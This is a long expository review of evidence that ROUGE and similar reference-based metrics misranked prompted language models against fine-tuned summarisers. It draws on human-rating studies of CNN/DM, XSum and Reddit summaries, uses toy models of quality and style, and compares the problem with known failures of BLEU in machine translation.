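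The copied openings were 50% longer than the references. Stiennon and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate that the openings would score 5.68 at the references' length, which cuts their lead from 0.69 points to 0.14. That estimate assumes that quality rises by 0.34 points per 100 characters, as it did among the copied openings. Among the references, it rose by only 0.14 points per 100 characters. At that rate, references as long as the openings (475 characters) would score about 5.77 and still trail by almost half a point. Length therefore accounts for between a third and four-fifths of the gap, depending on which text one adjusts.

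The researchers were surprised that the references did so badly and checked 143 of the comparisons themselves. In 20 of them, raters had scored the copied opening at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the website's editors had written the highlights for someone who had already read the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten contained information that was not in the article. Without these 20 cases, the references' relative score would have risen by about half a point, so a small share of very poor references did most of the damage. (Dropping them is a one-sided test, since seven cases went about as strongly the other way.)

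Under the rating rules, a summary with any statement that wasn't in the article could score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy, even if the statement was true. A CNN editor who added a correct date to a bullet point would have lost marks. The rule is reasonable for judging a summariser, which has only the article to work from, but a low score doesn't always mean the summary would have served the site's readers badly.

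*Enriching and Controlling Global Semantics for Text Summarization* (2021) found the opposite order. Four professional English speakers ranked summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles from worst to best. The references came first with an average preference score of 0.54, ahead of the paper's own model at 0.25, PEGASUS at −0.26 and BART at −0.29. This seems to conflict with SummEval, where experts rated BART and PEGASUS well above the references. The paper also tested the summaries with questions about each article's key information, and the references scored 94% and PEGASUS 27%. A gap that wide suggests the questions followed the references' choice of content, and the same idea of what matters may also have shaped the rankings.

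SummEval and the OpenAI study deserve more weight because both give concrete reasons for the low scores, and those reasons match. But the 2021 result suggests that the order depends on who the raters are and what they look for. It can also depend on whether they see the reference. According to *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), scores from a metric such as BERTScore could correlate positively with ratings from people who judged summaries against the reference and slightly negatively with ratings from people who judged without it.

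### Reddit posts and their authors' summaries

The OpenAI team did most of its work on Reddit, partly because copying text from the article worked so well on news. Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Users wrote these references as summaries, unlike the BBC's opening sentences, but nobody commissioned them or checked their quality. The researchers removed the worst and kept those of 24 to 48 tokens (word pieces, a little shorter than words on average).

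They first fine-tuned models on these references. Raters then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the team trained a reward model to predict which summary a rater would choose. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

Raters preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit references 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times larger, fine-tuned only to imitate the references, won 43% of the time. On a seven-point scale, raters gave the top score to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from a fine-tuned model of the same size.

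The feedback models had learned to write near the upper length limit, so Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. It used the source of each summary and the ratio of their lengths, which one can write as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\left(\theta_A-\theta_B+\beta\ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

Here θ is the strength of each source, L is the length of the summary, β is the effect of length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. This lowered the larger model's share of wins by about five percentage points, to about 65%.

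The feedback models had a built-in advantage because the team optimised them to please its own raters and then had its raters judge the results. The researchers agreed with the raters in these final comparisons 73% of the time, as often as the raters agreed with one another, so the preference was not unique to the hired raters. But the researchers had written the instructions and trained the raters, and a different group might have valued other things.

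The result also didn't transfer to news, where the larger feedback model scored 5.25 and the CNN/DM references scored 5.54. The comparison is unfair because the model's summaries were little more than half as long as the references and its developers had never trained it to summarise news. Still, a model that scores above one kind of human-written reference may score below another.

ROUGE already failed to track raters' preferences in this study, two years before the GPT-3 result. On Reddit, the feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the fine-tuned models that raters liked less. When two summaries came from the same model, raters preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time for the fine-tuned models and 50%, or chance, for the feedback model. Part of that drop may be because the feedback model's summaries were harder to choose between, since raters agreed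 with one another only 60% of the time on them, compared with about 70% on the fine-tuned models' summaries.

### HELM chose its models by ROUGE

In late 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, tested 30 prompted models from 12 organisations on 42 sets of tasks. Human evaluation of all 30 was too expensive, so the team limited it to the six that then had the highest ROUGE-2 scores on CNN/DM and XSum: text-davinci-002, the original GPT-3, and models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and Tsinghua University.

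This choice makes the six a poor sample for testing ROUGE. A model that wrote good summaries in a style unlike the references would have scored low and been excluded. The six also had similar scores by design, and this narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect.

HELM also put worked examples in its prompts. For summarisation, these pair an article with a reference, so the prompts contained a little of the style that scores well on the metric. Goyal and colleagues had given GPT-3 only an instruction, so a HELM score for text-davinci-002 comes from a different way of using the model.

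*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) reports ratings for the references alongside summaries by these six models and others, and calls XSum's references "terrible" for faithfulness and relevance. It does not find an inverted correlation in general, since ROUGE-L correlated positively with the raters' relevance scores on CNN/DM (tau = 0.72).

### These studies left out commissioned summaries

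In the GPT-3 study, raters preferred GPT-3 to BRIO. Other raters preferred BART, T5 and PEGASUS to CNN/DM's references, so GPT-3 would probably have beaten those references too. This is a reasonable guess for CNN/DM, even though the studies used different people, articles and instructions. It is weaker for XSum, where the Mechanical Turk workers found PEGASUS and the references about equal.

The chain doesn't cover summaries that a person writes carefully for the purpose. SummEval could have tested some, because it had ten additional human-written summaries for each article, but it used them only to compute the automatic scores. Of the human-written summaries, its experts rated only the original references. Stiennon and colleagues considered collecting a large set of high-quality human summaries to train a competing model, but found it too expensive.

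They found one hint that people could do better. They asked raters to improve existing summaries, some of them Reddit references and some written by fine-tuned models, with as few changes as possible. Other raters, who weren't told which version had been edited, preferred the edited one about 85% of the time. A few minutes of editing by a paid rater was thus often enough to improve on the references that the models had been compared with. In 2023 researchers compared prompted models' news summaries directly with those of paid writers.

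## How can a similarity score rank systems in the wrong order?

A reference-based metric ranks systems in the same order as raters only if summaries closer to the reference are also better. Two simple models with invented numbers show how that condition can fail.

### Systems that pass the reference

Suppose each system has a quality q from 0 to 10, where 10 is the quality that raters would ideally like, and the reference has a quality of 4. Raters prefer systems with higher q. The metric scores each system by how close its quality is to the reference's, giving it a similarity score of −|q − 4|.

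Four systems at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are at distances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from a reference at 4. Each better system is closer to the reference, so the metric orders all six pairs as the raters do, and Kendall's tau is +1. Now suppose researchers build three better systems, at 5, 7 and 9. Their distances are 1, 3 and 5, so the metric ranks the system at 5 first and the one at 9 last. The raters rank them in the reverse order, and tau is −1. The order reverses because these systems are already better than the reference, so each further improvement increases their distance from it.

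There is a simple rule for any pair. If system b is better than system a and the reference has quality r, the metric ranks them correctly when

$$|b-r|<|a-r|\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{a+b}{2}<r$$

The metric ranks two systems correctly when their midpoint lies below the reference. It therefore ranks systems at 2 and 5 correctly, because their midpoint is 3.5, but gets 2 and 7 wrong, because their midpoint is 4.5. Across all seven systems, it ranks ten pairs correctly, nine incorrectly and two as ties, which gives a tau of 0.05. A researcher who saw only the tau might mistake the scores for random noise, although they rank the weak systems in the correct order and the strong ones in reverse order.

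ROUGE can rank systems in the wrong order when the references have flaws. The Falcao reference, for example, invites readers to click for more football news. A summary that leaves this out is better, but it has lower recall because it matches fewer of the reference's words. Similarly, if a reference omits the article's main point, a summary that includes it loses precision because those words don't match the reference.

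However, a single line leaves out a lot. It implies that a perfect reference would make the metric perfect, but two careful people can summarise the same article in quite different words.

### Adding style

Summaries also differ in ways that don't make them better or worse, such as sentence length, the amount of rephrasing and the number of specific details. Goyal and colleagues found that on the CNN articles, GPT-3's sentences averaged 23 words and BRIO's averaged 16. GPT-3 also used fewer names, dates and figures (10.5 per 100 words, compared with 12.9 for BRIO), though its summaries covered more of the article. On the BBC articles, 42% of GPT-3's two-word sequences did not appear in the article, compared with 61% for BRIO, which was closer to XSum's highly abstractive references. The prompts matched the number of sentences in each dataset's references but no other feature of their style.

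To include style in the model, give each system a second coordinate s, which has no effect on the raters. The metric now measures the ordinary distance between two points on a plane:

$$d=\sqrt{(q-q_{\text{ref}})^2+(s-s_{\text{ref}})^2}$$

The reference has quality 4 and style 0. Systems A and B are fine-tuned, so both have a style close to the reference's, 0.5, and their qualities are 3 and 3.5. System C is a prompted model with quality 5 and style 4. The table gives each system's distance from this reference and from two alternatives.

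| Reference (quality, style) | A (3, 0.5) | B (3.5, 0.5) | C (5, 4) | Metric's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1.12 | 0.71 | 4.12 | B, A, C |
| (6, 0) | 3.04 | 2.55 | 4.12 | B, A, C |
| (6, 4) | 4.61 | 4.30 | 1.00 | C, B, A |

Raters would order the systems C, B, A. With the original reference, the metric ranks C last, which gives a tau of −1/3, the same as for GPT-3, BRIO and T0 on CNN. This match proves nothing, because it is easy to produce with only three systems. The metric still ranks C last when the reference's quality is raised to 6, because C's difference in style outweighs its lead in quality. The one-dimensional rule predicts a correct order here, since the reference is now better than all three systems. If the reference stays in style 0, its quality must exceed 9.5 for C to rank first. Moving it to style 4 while keeping its quality at 6 makes the order correct.

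However, changing the reference's style only moves the advantage from fine-tuned systems to prompted ones. A poor prompted system, D, with quality 2 and style 4, would be at a distance of 4.00 from the new reference at (6, 4). The metric would therefore rank D above both A and B, although raters would put it last.

The ranking also depends on how heavily the metric weighs style. If the squared difference in style counted for less than a third of its present weight, the metric would rank C first with the reference at (6, 0). A metric that gives credit for synonyms might weigh style less than ROUGE does. But with the original reference at quality 4, no reduction would put C first, because B is closer to that reference in quality too.

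These models lead to different predictions. If the references' quality is the only problem, better references should fix the metric for any systems they surpass, whatever the systems' style. With the old references, the metric should also reverse the order within any group of systems that are better than those references, including a group of prompted models. If style matters, better references should fix the metric reliably only when their style suits the systems being compared, and the metric can fail even with references that raters like. Both problems can occur together, as they do for system C with the original reference.

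### Right within a family, wrong between families

A metric that favors one style by a fixed amount can rank similar systems correctly but get the order wrong whenever it compares systems of different kinds. In this invented example, ROUGE rises two points for each extra 0.2 in the human rating within either family, but fine-tuned systems score 16 points higher than prompted models of the same quality.

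| System | Family | ROUGE-1 | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Fine-tuned | 40 | 3.4 |
| F2 | Fine-tuned | 42 | 3.6 |
| F3 | Fine-tuned | 44 | 3.8 |
| P1 | Prompted | 30 | 4.0 |
| P2 | Prompted | 32 | 4.2 |
| P3 | Prompted | 34 | 4.4 |

Within each family, ROUGE ranks all three pairs in the same order as the raters, so tau is +1. Between the families, it ranks all nine pairs in the opposite order. Across all six systems, tau is (6 − 9) / 15, or −0.2. ROUGE would rank a prompted model above a fine-tuned one only if raters scored it more than 1.6 points higher. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* found a milder version of this pattern on CNN/DM, where ROUGE-L matched human ratings better within each group of models than across groups.

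A high overall correlation can hide the error. Suppose that a metric ranks n fine-tuned systems perfectly, and that someone adds one prompted model that raters put first and the metric puts last. The new model adds n disagreements to the n(n − 1)/2 agreements, so

$$\tau=\frac{n(n-1)/2-n}{n(n+1)/2}=\frac{n-3}{n+1}$$

Tau is −1/3 with two fine-tuned systems and 0.76 with 16, even though the metric ranks the best system last in both cases. Most researchers would take a tau of 0.76 as support for the metric.

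Machine translation researchers had encountered this problem long before. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, examined seven Arabic-to-English entries in a 2005 evaluation run by NIST. Six were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same translated texts, and most were tuned to score well on BLEU, the field's standard reference-based metric. For the remaining entry, English speakers chose among automatic translations of each phrase and then edited the result. Human judges ranked this entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. Among the six similar systems, BLEU scores accounted for 87% of the variation in ratings of how much meaning a translation preserved. With the edited entry included, the figure fell to 14%.

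Human editing makes that entry a special case, so Callison-Burch and colleagues also tested Systran, a fully automatic system built on hand-written rules. They compared it with two statistical systems on 300 French sentences and found that BLEU vastly underestimated Systran's quality. They concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems that work in similar ways, but not for comparing radically different systems.

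Hovy (2007), in *Investigating Why BLEU Penalizes Non-Statistical Systems*, described the same pattern in a US defence research programme. BLEU more or less followed human judgement for statistical systems, but gave rule-based systems artificially low scores as translations improved. Hovy suggested that this happened because rule-based systems rearranged sentences more freely and used more general wording, while the references were probably more specific. General wording may also have lowered the scores of GPT-3's CNN summaries, since names and figures are easy to match word for word and GPT-3 included fewer of them. Neither Hovy's slides nor the 2022 study tested how much of the difference in scores this explains.

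*Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) found a related failure in news summarisation with commissioned references. It used the DUC evaluations of 2005 to 2007, in which people and programs each wrote up to 250 words to answer a question from a set of 25 to 50 news articles. NIST's assessors rated how well each summary provided the information requested. ROUGE correlated strongly with these ratings among the systems and also among the human writers. But the best systems matched the human writers on ROUGE, while the assessors still rated every system significantly lower.

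Some of this gap came from the raters, who had written the human summaries and slightly favoured their own. In 2007 they gave their own summaries an average of 4.87 out of 5 and other people's 4.65. The systems averaged only about 2.6, so self-preference can't explain most of the gap. Some systems also stopped mid-sentence when they reached the word limit. They averaged 2.46, against 2.79 for the systems that finished their sentences, but their ROUGE scores did not differ significantly. The result was closer to a false tie than to an inversion, and it favoured machines over people. Even so, commissioning the references does not by itself make ROUGE fair across different kinds of writer.

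The same concern has since come up in question generation, where a program writes questions about a text. *QGEval* (2024) suggests that reference-based metrics favour models with supervised training because these models are good at producing questions like the references.

### High scores and close scores

Before 2022, researchers testing the limits of summarisation metrics mostly varied how high the scores were or how close together they were, and did not compare fine-tuned systems with strong prompted ones. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, noted that the human ratings then used to check metrics came from the DUC evaluations and their successor, TAC, whose best systems had become baselines for later work. A metric that agreed with people about those summaries might not agree with them about better ones.

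Nobody had rated better summaries of the same articles, so Peyrard compared the metrics with one another instead of with human ratings. He used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and selects candidates, to search for extractive summaries that scored well on each of five reference-based metrics. This produced about 160,000 summaries, ranging from random selections of sentences to summaries with nearly the best possible scores. Peyrard then kept those that beat LexRank, a common extractive baseline, on at least one metric.

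The correlation (tau) between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 for the summaries that people had rated, but −0.19 for the high-scoring summaries. Between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-WE, a version that gives credit for related words, it fell from 0.64 to 0.02. Peyrard compared this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses in part of it. Any metric can separate obviously bad summaries from good ones, and these easy cases produce a high overall correlation.

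Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, challenged this interpretation. They divided each document's range of scores into equal thirds and found that metrics disagreed in all three. On CNN/DM, for example, the tau between ROUGE-1 and BERTScore was 0.72 over the full range, but 0.38 in the bottom third, 0.45 in the middle and 0.40 at the top. They concluded that metrics disagree when the range of scores is narrow, whether the scores are high or low, probably because summaries with similar scores resemble one another and are hard to rank.

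Peyrard considered and rejected this possibility because the high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range and the human-rated ones 35%. Equal thirds are a more direct test, and produced no negative correlations. Peyrard's selection rule may also have exaggerated the disagreement. A summary that scored poorly on one metric could stay in the sample only by scoring well on another, which lowers the correlation between them. The evidence therefore favours Bhandari and colleagues. They also found that metrics disagreed more when the reference was more abstractive, and advised caution with XSum.

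Deutsch and colleagues similarly found that ROUGE did little better than chance at ordering close pairs of systems as people did. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* repeated the test with 12 fine-tuned systems on CNN/DM, dividing the 66 pairs into six equal groups by the difference in their human scores. ROUGE-1 correctly ordered six of the 11 closest pairs, nine of the next 11, and all of the other 44.

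The human scores in that test measured how many facts from the reference appeared in the summary, so the result is weaker support for trusting large gaps than it looks. The ratings in REALSumm, on which ROUGE had done better overall than on SummEval, also measured overlap with the reference's content. Raters who score summaries this way are judging closeness to the reference, so they would tend to agree with ROUGE even when the systems' summaries were better than the reference. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, raters from the same pool of workers also judged the 12 systems' summaries against the article alone. With those ratings, tau for ROUGE-1 was −0.21, which is within the range of chance.

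Comparing nearly equal systems also causes a different kind of error from comparing systems of different families. When two systems are nearly equal, small accidents of wording and sampling can decide which one scores higher, so the metric's order is close to random and tau is near zero. Scoring more articles reduces this error. Deutsch and colleagues found that scoring systems on all of CNN/DM's test articles, instead of the roughly 100 that people had rated, removed about 99% of the variance in a system's average score. But when systems come from different families, an advantage in style shifts scores in the same direction on every article, so averaging over more articles measures the advantage more precisely without removing it. A large gap in scores doesn't rule out this error, because the advantage may have caused the gap.

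None of these tests could have revealed what would happen with GPT-3. Peyrard's method detects trouble when metrics disagree, but in 2022 the reference-based metrics all ranked BRIO above GPT-3. Peyrard also called for human ratings of high-scoring summaries, but GPT-3's average ROUGE-L on CNN was lower than the score for copying the first three sentences. Deutsch and colleagues recommended focusing new human comparisons on systems with similar scores. GPT-3 and BRIO were 6.7 points apart on CNN, so a study that followed this advice would have left that pair out.

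## Were the references too poor to be a standard?

One explanation for GPT-3's low ROUGE scores is that the references were bad summaries, so a system could score lower by writing better ones. If that fully explains the scores, raters should score the references below the systems, and ROUGE should rank the systems correctly when given better references. Tianyi Zhang, Faisal Ladhak and colleagues tested both predictions in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, posted in January 2023 and published in revised form a year later. Raters did score the references below most of the systems. Yet ROUGE still ranked the systems well on some qualities, which would be unexpected if bad references were the only problem.

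### The references against 18 systems

Zhang and colleagues had ten language models summarise 100 articles from CNN/DM and 100 from XSum. They prompted all ten with five example articles and their references, and also prompted the six OpenAI models with an instruction alone. Including BRIO and PEGASUS, they tested 18 systems, or 17 on XSum, where one model returned empty summaries. Three Mechanical Turk workers, from a pool of 30 who had passed the checks for HELM, judged whether each summary was faithful (supported by the article) and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

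The table compares the references with Instruct Davinci, which is text-davinci-002 prompted with only an instruction. Faithfulness is an average of yes-or-no ratings, so 0.37 means 37% were "yes". The last column is the system-level tau between ROUGE-L and the raters' scores.

| Dataset and quality | References | Instruct Davinci | Systems rated above the references | ROUGE-L, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
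| CNN/DM, faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 14 of 18 | 0.54 |
| CNN/DM, coherence | 3.20 | 4.15 | 15 of 18 | 0.48 |
| CNN/DM, relevance | 3.94 | 4.60 | 14 of 18 | 0.72 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.97 | 16 of 17 | −0.27 |
| XSum, coherence | 4.13 | 4.41 | 12 of 17 | 0.71 |
| XSum, relevance | 3.00 | 4.28 | 16 of 17 | 0.30 |

Most of the systems that scored below the references were versions of the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. Without examples in the prompt, they often generated text unrelated to the request. Size mattered much less than instruction tuning. On CNN/DM, an instruction-tuned model that Zhang and colleagues believe had 350 million parameters scored 4.26 for relevance, while the original GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 3.50.

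The raters agreed on 75% of faithfulness judgements, 81% of coherence scores and 86% of relevance scores. The last two figures are less impressive than they look, because any two scores of 3 or more counted as agreement. If 90% of scores were that high, two people scoring at random would agree 82% of the time. But the gaps between the references and Instruct Davinci are large, and the low coherence of CNN/DM's references matches what SummEval's experts found.

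### True sentences without support

XSum's faithfulness score of 0.37 doesn't necessarily mean that the BBC published false summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had already examined the causes of such scores in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They trained annotators to mark every phrase that the article did not support, both in the references for 500 XSum articles and in summaries by four systems trained on XSum. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add something that the article doesn't contain.

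All three annotators marked at least one word as a hallucination in 76.9% of the references. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 73.1% of references, and intrinsic ones in 7.4%, less than half the rate of any system. The main cause is that XSum removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference, and that sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article.

The best system, BERTS2S, had a similar overall rate of hallucination, 73.1%, but when annotators checked the systems' summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search, they found over 90% of its hallucinations to be erroneous. Maynez and colleagues left the references out of this check because they presumed them to be factual. Journalists know the years they add to opening sentences, but a model trained on thousands of those sentences learns to add years whether or not it has the information to get them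 right.

ROUGE can reward this habit. One article covers Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. Its reference gives the year of the election, 2016, which isn't in the article. A fine-tuned version of GPT also produced "2016" and got credit for the match, though the same sentence called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was seeking the Labour nomination. To get that credit, a summariser has to add information that isn't in the article, which breaks the rule that raters apply to it.

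Maynez and colleagues also used a separate model to pick whichever of the four systems' summaries seemed best supported by each article. Compared with BERTS2S alone, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. This is a small but direct case of summaries becoming more faithful and scoring worse, though some of the fall is unsurprising because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores.

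"Poor" is an ambiguous word for these references. In the January 2023 version of *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang and colleagues called the references in both datasets "extremely low quality". In the published version, they dropped that phrase and wrote that the references came from a different context, where CNN's bullet points, for instance, may work perfectly well. They still objected to using such text to train or test general news summarisers.

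### Five references in a prompt

Zhang and colleagues used the worked examples to test how seeing references affects a model's summaries. This comparison is cleaner than the one between T0 and GPT-3 on Newsroom because only the prompt changes. With five XSum references in the prompt, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. For Instruct Curie, the next smaller model, faithfulness fell from 0.96 to 0.85 and relevance from 4.34 to 3.80.

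The examples also improved some scores. Instruct Davinci's coherence on XSum rose from 4.41 to 4.83, the highest in the study, and its relevance barely moved. On CNN/DM its scores fell slightly on all three qualities, by 0.11 at most. The CNN/DM examples helped the original GPT-3 a great deal, raising its relevance from 3.50 to 4.34, presumably because they showed it what the task was. The XSum result calls for some caution because the researchers chose very short articles, of 50 to 150 tokens, to fit five examples into a prompt. A short article may leave more of its reference unsupported than a typical one does.

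This pattern probably explains why ROUGE-L correlated positively with raters' scores for coherence on XSum (0.71) but negatively with their scores for faithfulness (−0.27). Systems that had seen XSum's references, through examples or fine-tuning, tended to write fluent single sentences with unsupported details. BRIO scored 4.68 for coherence and 0.58 for faithfulness, and PEGASUS scored 4.73 and 0.57. Summaries that resembled the references, and so had higher ROUGE-L scores, tended to be more coherent but less faithful.

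The negative figure is weak evidence of an inverted correlation. With 17 systems, chance alone gives tau a standard deviation of about 0.18, so −0.27 is only one and a half standard deviations below zero. The other four reference-based metrics also had negative correlations, from −0.08 to −0.23, but these results aren't independent, because the metrics compared the same summaries with the same references. A safer reading is that these metrics gave no useful information about faithfulness on XSum. Two metrics that don't use the reference, QAFactEval and BLANC, did track faithfulness, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.50.

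### Why ROUGE still worked for relevance on CNN/DM

The CNN/DM relevance result is a problem for the idea that a reference must be better than the systems it ranks. In the one-dimensional model of quality, systems that are all better than the reference are ranked in reverse order. Raters scored 14 of the 18 systems above the references for relevance, yet tau was 0.72.

The three weakest systems don't account for the high figure on their own. These were the versions of the original GPT-3 that worked without examples, which scored between 1.84 and 3.50 for relevance, and 48 of the 153 pairs include at least one of them. Even if ROUGE-L ordered all 48 correctly, tau for the other 15 systems would have to be at least about 0.59 to give 0.72 overall. Raters scored 14 of those 15 above the references, which got 3.94, and the other at 3.85. Under the one-dimensional model, ROUGE-L should have ranked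 the 15 in almost exactly the reverse of the raters' order, but its ranking was mostly right.

The likely reason is that many of a reference's faults lower every system's score by about the same amount. For instance, no sensible summary would include a reference's link to other football news, so every system loses a little recall. The rest of the reference still names the main people and events, so summaries that cover them match more of its words. A fault changes the ranking only when some systems reproduce it and others don't, as happened with XSum's unsupported details.

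Zhang and colleagues noticed that reference-based metrics did better on the qualities for which the references scored well. Their four results for coherence and relevance fit this pattern closely. ROUGE-L's tau was 0.30 where the references scored 3.00, 0.48 where they scored 3.20, and about 0.7 where they scored 3.94 or 4.13. Four results are too few to establish a rule, and exposure to the references could also explain the coherence result on XSum. Still, the results suggest that a reference needs to be reasonably good on the quality being measured, though not necessarily better than the systems' summaries.

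None of this corrected ROUGE-L's ranking of GPT-3 and BRIO. On CNN/DM, the metric still placed the fine-tuned systems above the prompted ones, although raters scored Instruct Davinci higher than BRIO for relevance, 4.60 to 4.40. Among the prompted models, one that led another by more than five ROUGE-L points usually also had a higher relevance rating, as the models of quality and style would predict.

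Ranking fine-tuned systems above better prompted ones has little effect on the overall correlation, because only five of the 16 prompted systems scored above BRIO and PEGASUS for relevance. If ROUGE-L ranked both fine-tuned systems above all five, it would get ten of the 153 pairs wrong, which would lower tau by only 0.13. Twelve of the 18 systems had also seen CNN/DM references in training or in their prompts, so this was an easier test than the one in 2022, when GPT-3 was given only an instruction.

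### Hired writers against the model

To test how well people summarise when they set out to do so, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers through Upwork, choosing them for their results on five trial articles. The writers had experience with blog posts, product descriptions and similar work. Three writers summarised each of 100 articles, half from each dataset, in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. For XSum, they worked from the full article, including the opening sentence that the dataset removes. Each summary took 12 to 15 minutes and paid $4.

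Length could have decided the comparison, so the researchers matched the summaries' lengths. Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its word limit and produced about 50 words when asked for 25. In the final set, the writers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's averaged 52.0.

The writers and Instruct Davinci still had very different styles. Instruct Davinci copied passages averaging 12.1 words from the article, compared with 2.07 for the writers, though nobody had told the writers to rephrase. In ten pairs the researchers analysed by hand, the model sometimes copied whole sentences and the writers never did.

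Mechanical Turk workers rated a sample of the writers' commissioned summaries far above the scraped references on the usual scales, and close to the model's summaries.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Scraped references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

Six people then compared the writers' and the model's summaries in 100 pairs without knowing which was which. Overall, they preferred the two equally often. They judged the more heavily rephrased summary more informative 51.1% of the time, so heavier rephrasing brought no clear benefit.

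The raters' agreement on overall preference was 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, barely above chance, compared with 0.32 on the question about information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the summaries were close enough in quality for the choice to depend on each rater's taste in style. They cite a rater who was also one of the writers. This rater rephrased freely when writing but preferred the model's summaries, which copied more from the article, 57% of the time. But chance could produce 57% on 100 pairs, so this example is weak evidence. The low agreement suggests that few pairs had an obvious winner. It also means that the study could have missed a modest difference in quality, because noisy judgements pull an average towards a tie.

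### What new references repaired

Zhang and colleagues replaced XSum's references with the writers' summaries and recomputed ROUGE-L. Its correlation with faithfulness, which had been negative, became what they describe as much more positive. They show this in a scatter plot but give no value for tau.

The repair covers one metric, one quality and one dataset, with new references for only 50 articles. The researchers picked the case where the old references were known to be worst. That is a fair choice for a first trial, but it leaves the other qualities untested. The new references were also more faithful, about twice as long as the BBC's sentences, and no longer in the style that BRIO and PEGASUS had learned, and any of these changes could have helped.

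Replacing the references may strengthen a metric's correlation with human ratings of one quality but weaken it for another. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) rescored the same human-rated systems against references written by a language model. On XSum, ROUGE-L's tau rose from 0.26 to 0.71 for relevance but fell from 0.68 to 0.50 for coherence. One would expect this fall if the original correlation with coherence came from exposure to the BBC's sentences.

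Wang, Zhang and Wang (2023) commissioned a larger set of references for *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models*. Three news experts wrote summaries for 200 articles from each dataset. Each summary had to include the people or organisations involved, the date, the event and its result, wherever the article supplied them. One expert led the writing, the other two checked each summary, and they revised it until all three approved. A CNN/DM summary took 25 to 30 minutes, and a single-sentence XSum summary took 15 to 20.

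Wang and colleagues scored text-davinci-002 and three fine-tuned models against both sets of references. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

| References | PEGASUS | BART | T5 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, original | 36.86 | 37.15 | 37.01 | 27.51 |
| CNN/DM, expert | 33.84 | 34.30 | 34.34 | 34.25 |
| XSum, original | 29.30 | 26.78 | 24.73 | 15.86 |
| XSum, expert | 17.03 | 17.93 | 19.46 | 25.42 |

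On XSum, the expert references exactly reversed the ROUGE-L ranking of the four systems. GPT-3 went from last place by almost nine points to first by six. On CNN/DM, it went from more than nine points behind to a tie. Raters in the same study mostly scored GPT-3 above all the fine-tuned models on both datasets, so the expert references brought ROUGE-L into line with the raters on XSum and closer to them on CNN/DM.

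This swap is better controlled than the one with freelance writers, because the expert references were nearly the same length as the originals (51 words against 50 on CNN/DM, and 23 against 22 on XSum). But their style was also closer to GPT-3's. On CNN/DM the average sentence grew from about 14 words to 19, and Goyal and colleagues had measured 16 for BRIO and 23 for GPT-3. On XSum, where GPT-3 had rephrased less than BRIO, the share of two-word sequences that don't appear in the article fell from 88% to 71%. The experiment shows that GPT-3's low scores depended on the particular references, but not how much of the change came from the references' quality.

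### The best-rated translations were not the best references

In machine translation, researchers can separate quality from style because they have rated several human references for the same text. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) uses the English-to-German news test from WMT, an annual translation evaluation. Human translators tend to follow the source sentence's word order and word choice, a style known as translationese. A metric that compares word sequences will then favour systems that do the same.

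Freitag and colleagues commissioned a second professional translation of the 2019 test. They also asked linguists to paraphrase both translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. Raters scored how well each version conveyed the source on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers could also assemble references better than any single translator's by taking the highest-rated version of each sentence.

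They used these references to score three systems that BLEU was known to misjudge. One had learned only from pairs of translated sentences, and raters gave it 84.5. The other two had also learned from ordinary German text and wrote more natural German. Raters gave 86.1 to the one that used automatic post-editing and 87.8 to the one that used back-translation.

| Reference | Its own rating | Pairs only | Post-editing | Back-translation | Right order? |
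|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard translation | 85.3 | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 | No |
| Best of both translations | 92.8 | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 | No |
| Best of translations and paraphrases | 95.3 | 27.2 | 25.8 | 27.5 | No |
| Paraphrase of the standard translation | 81.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 | Yes |

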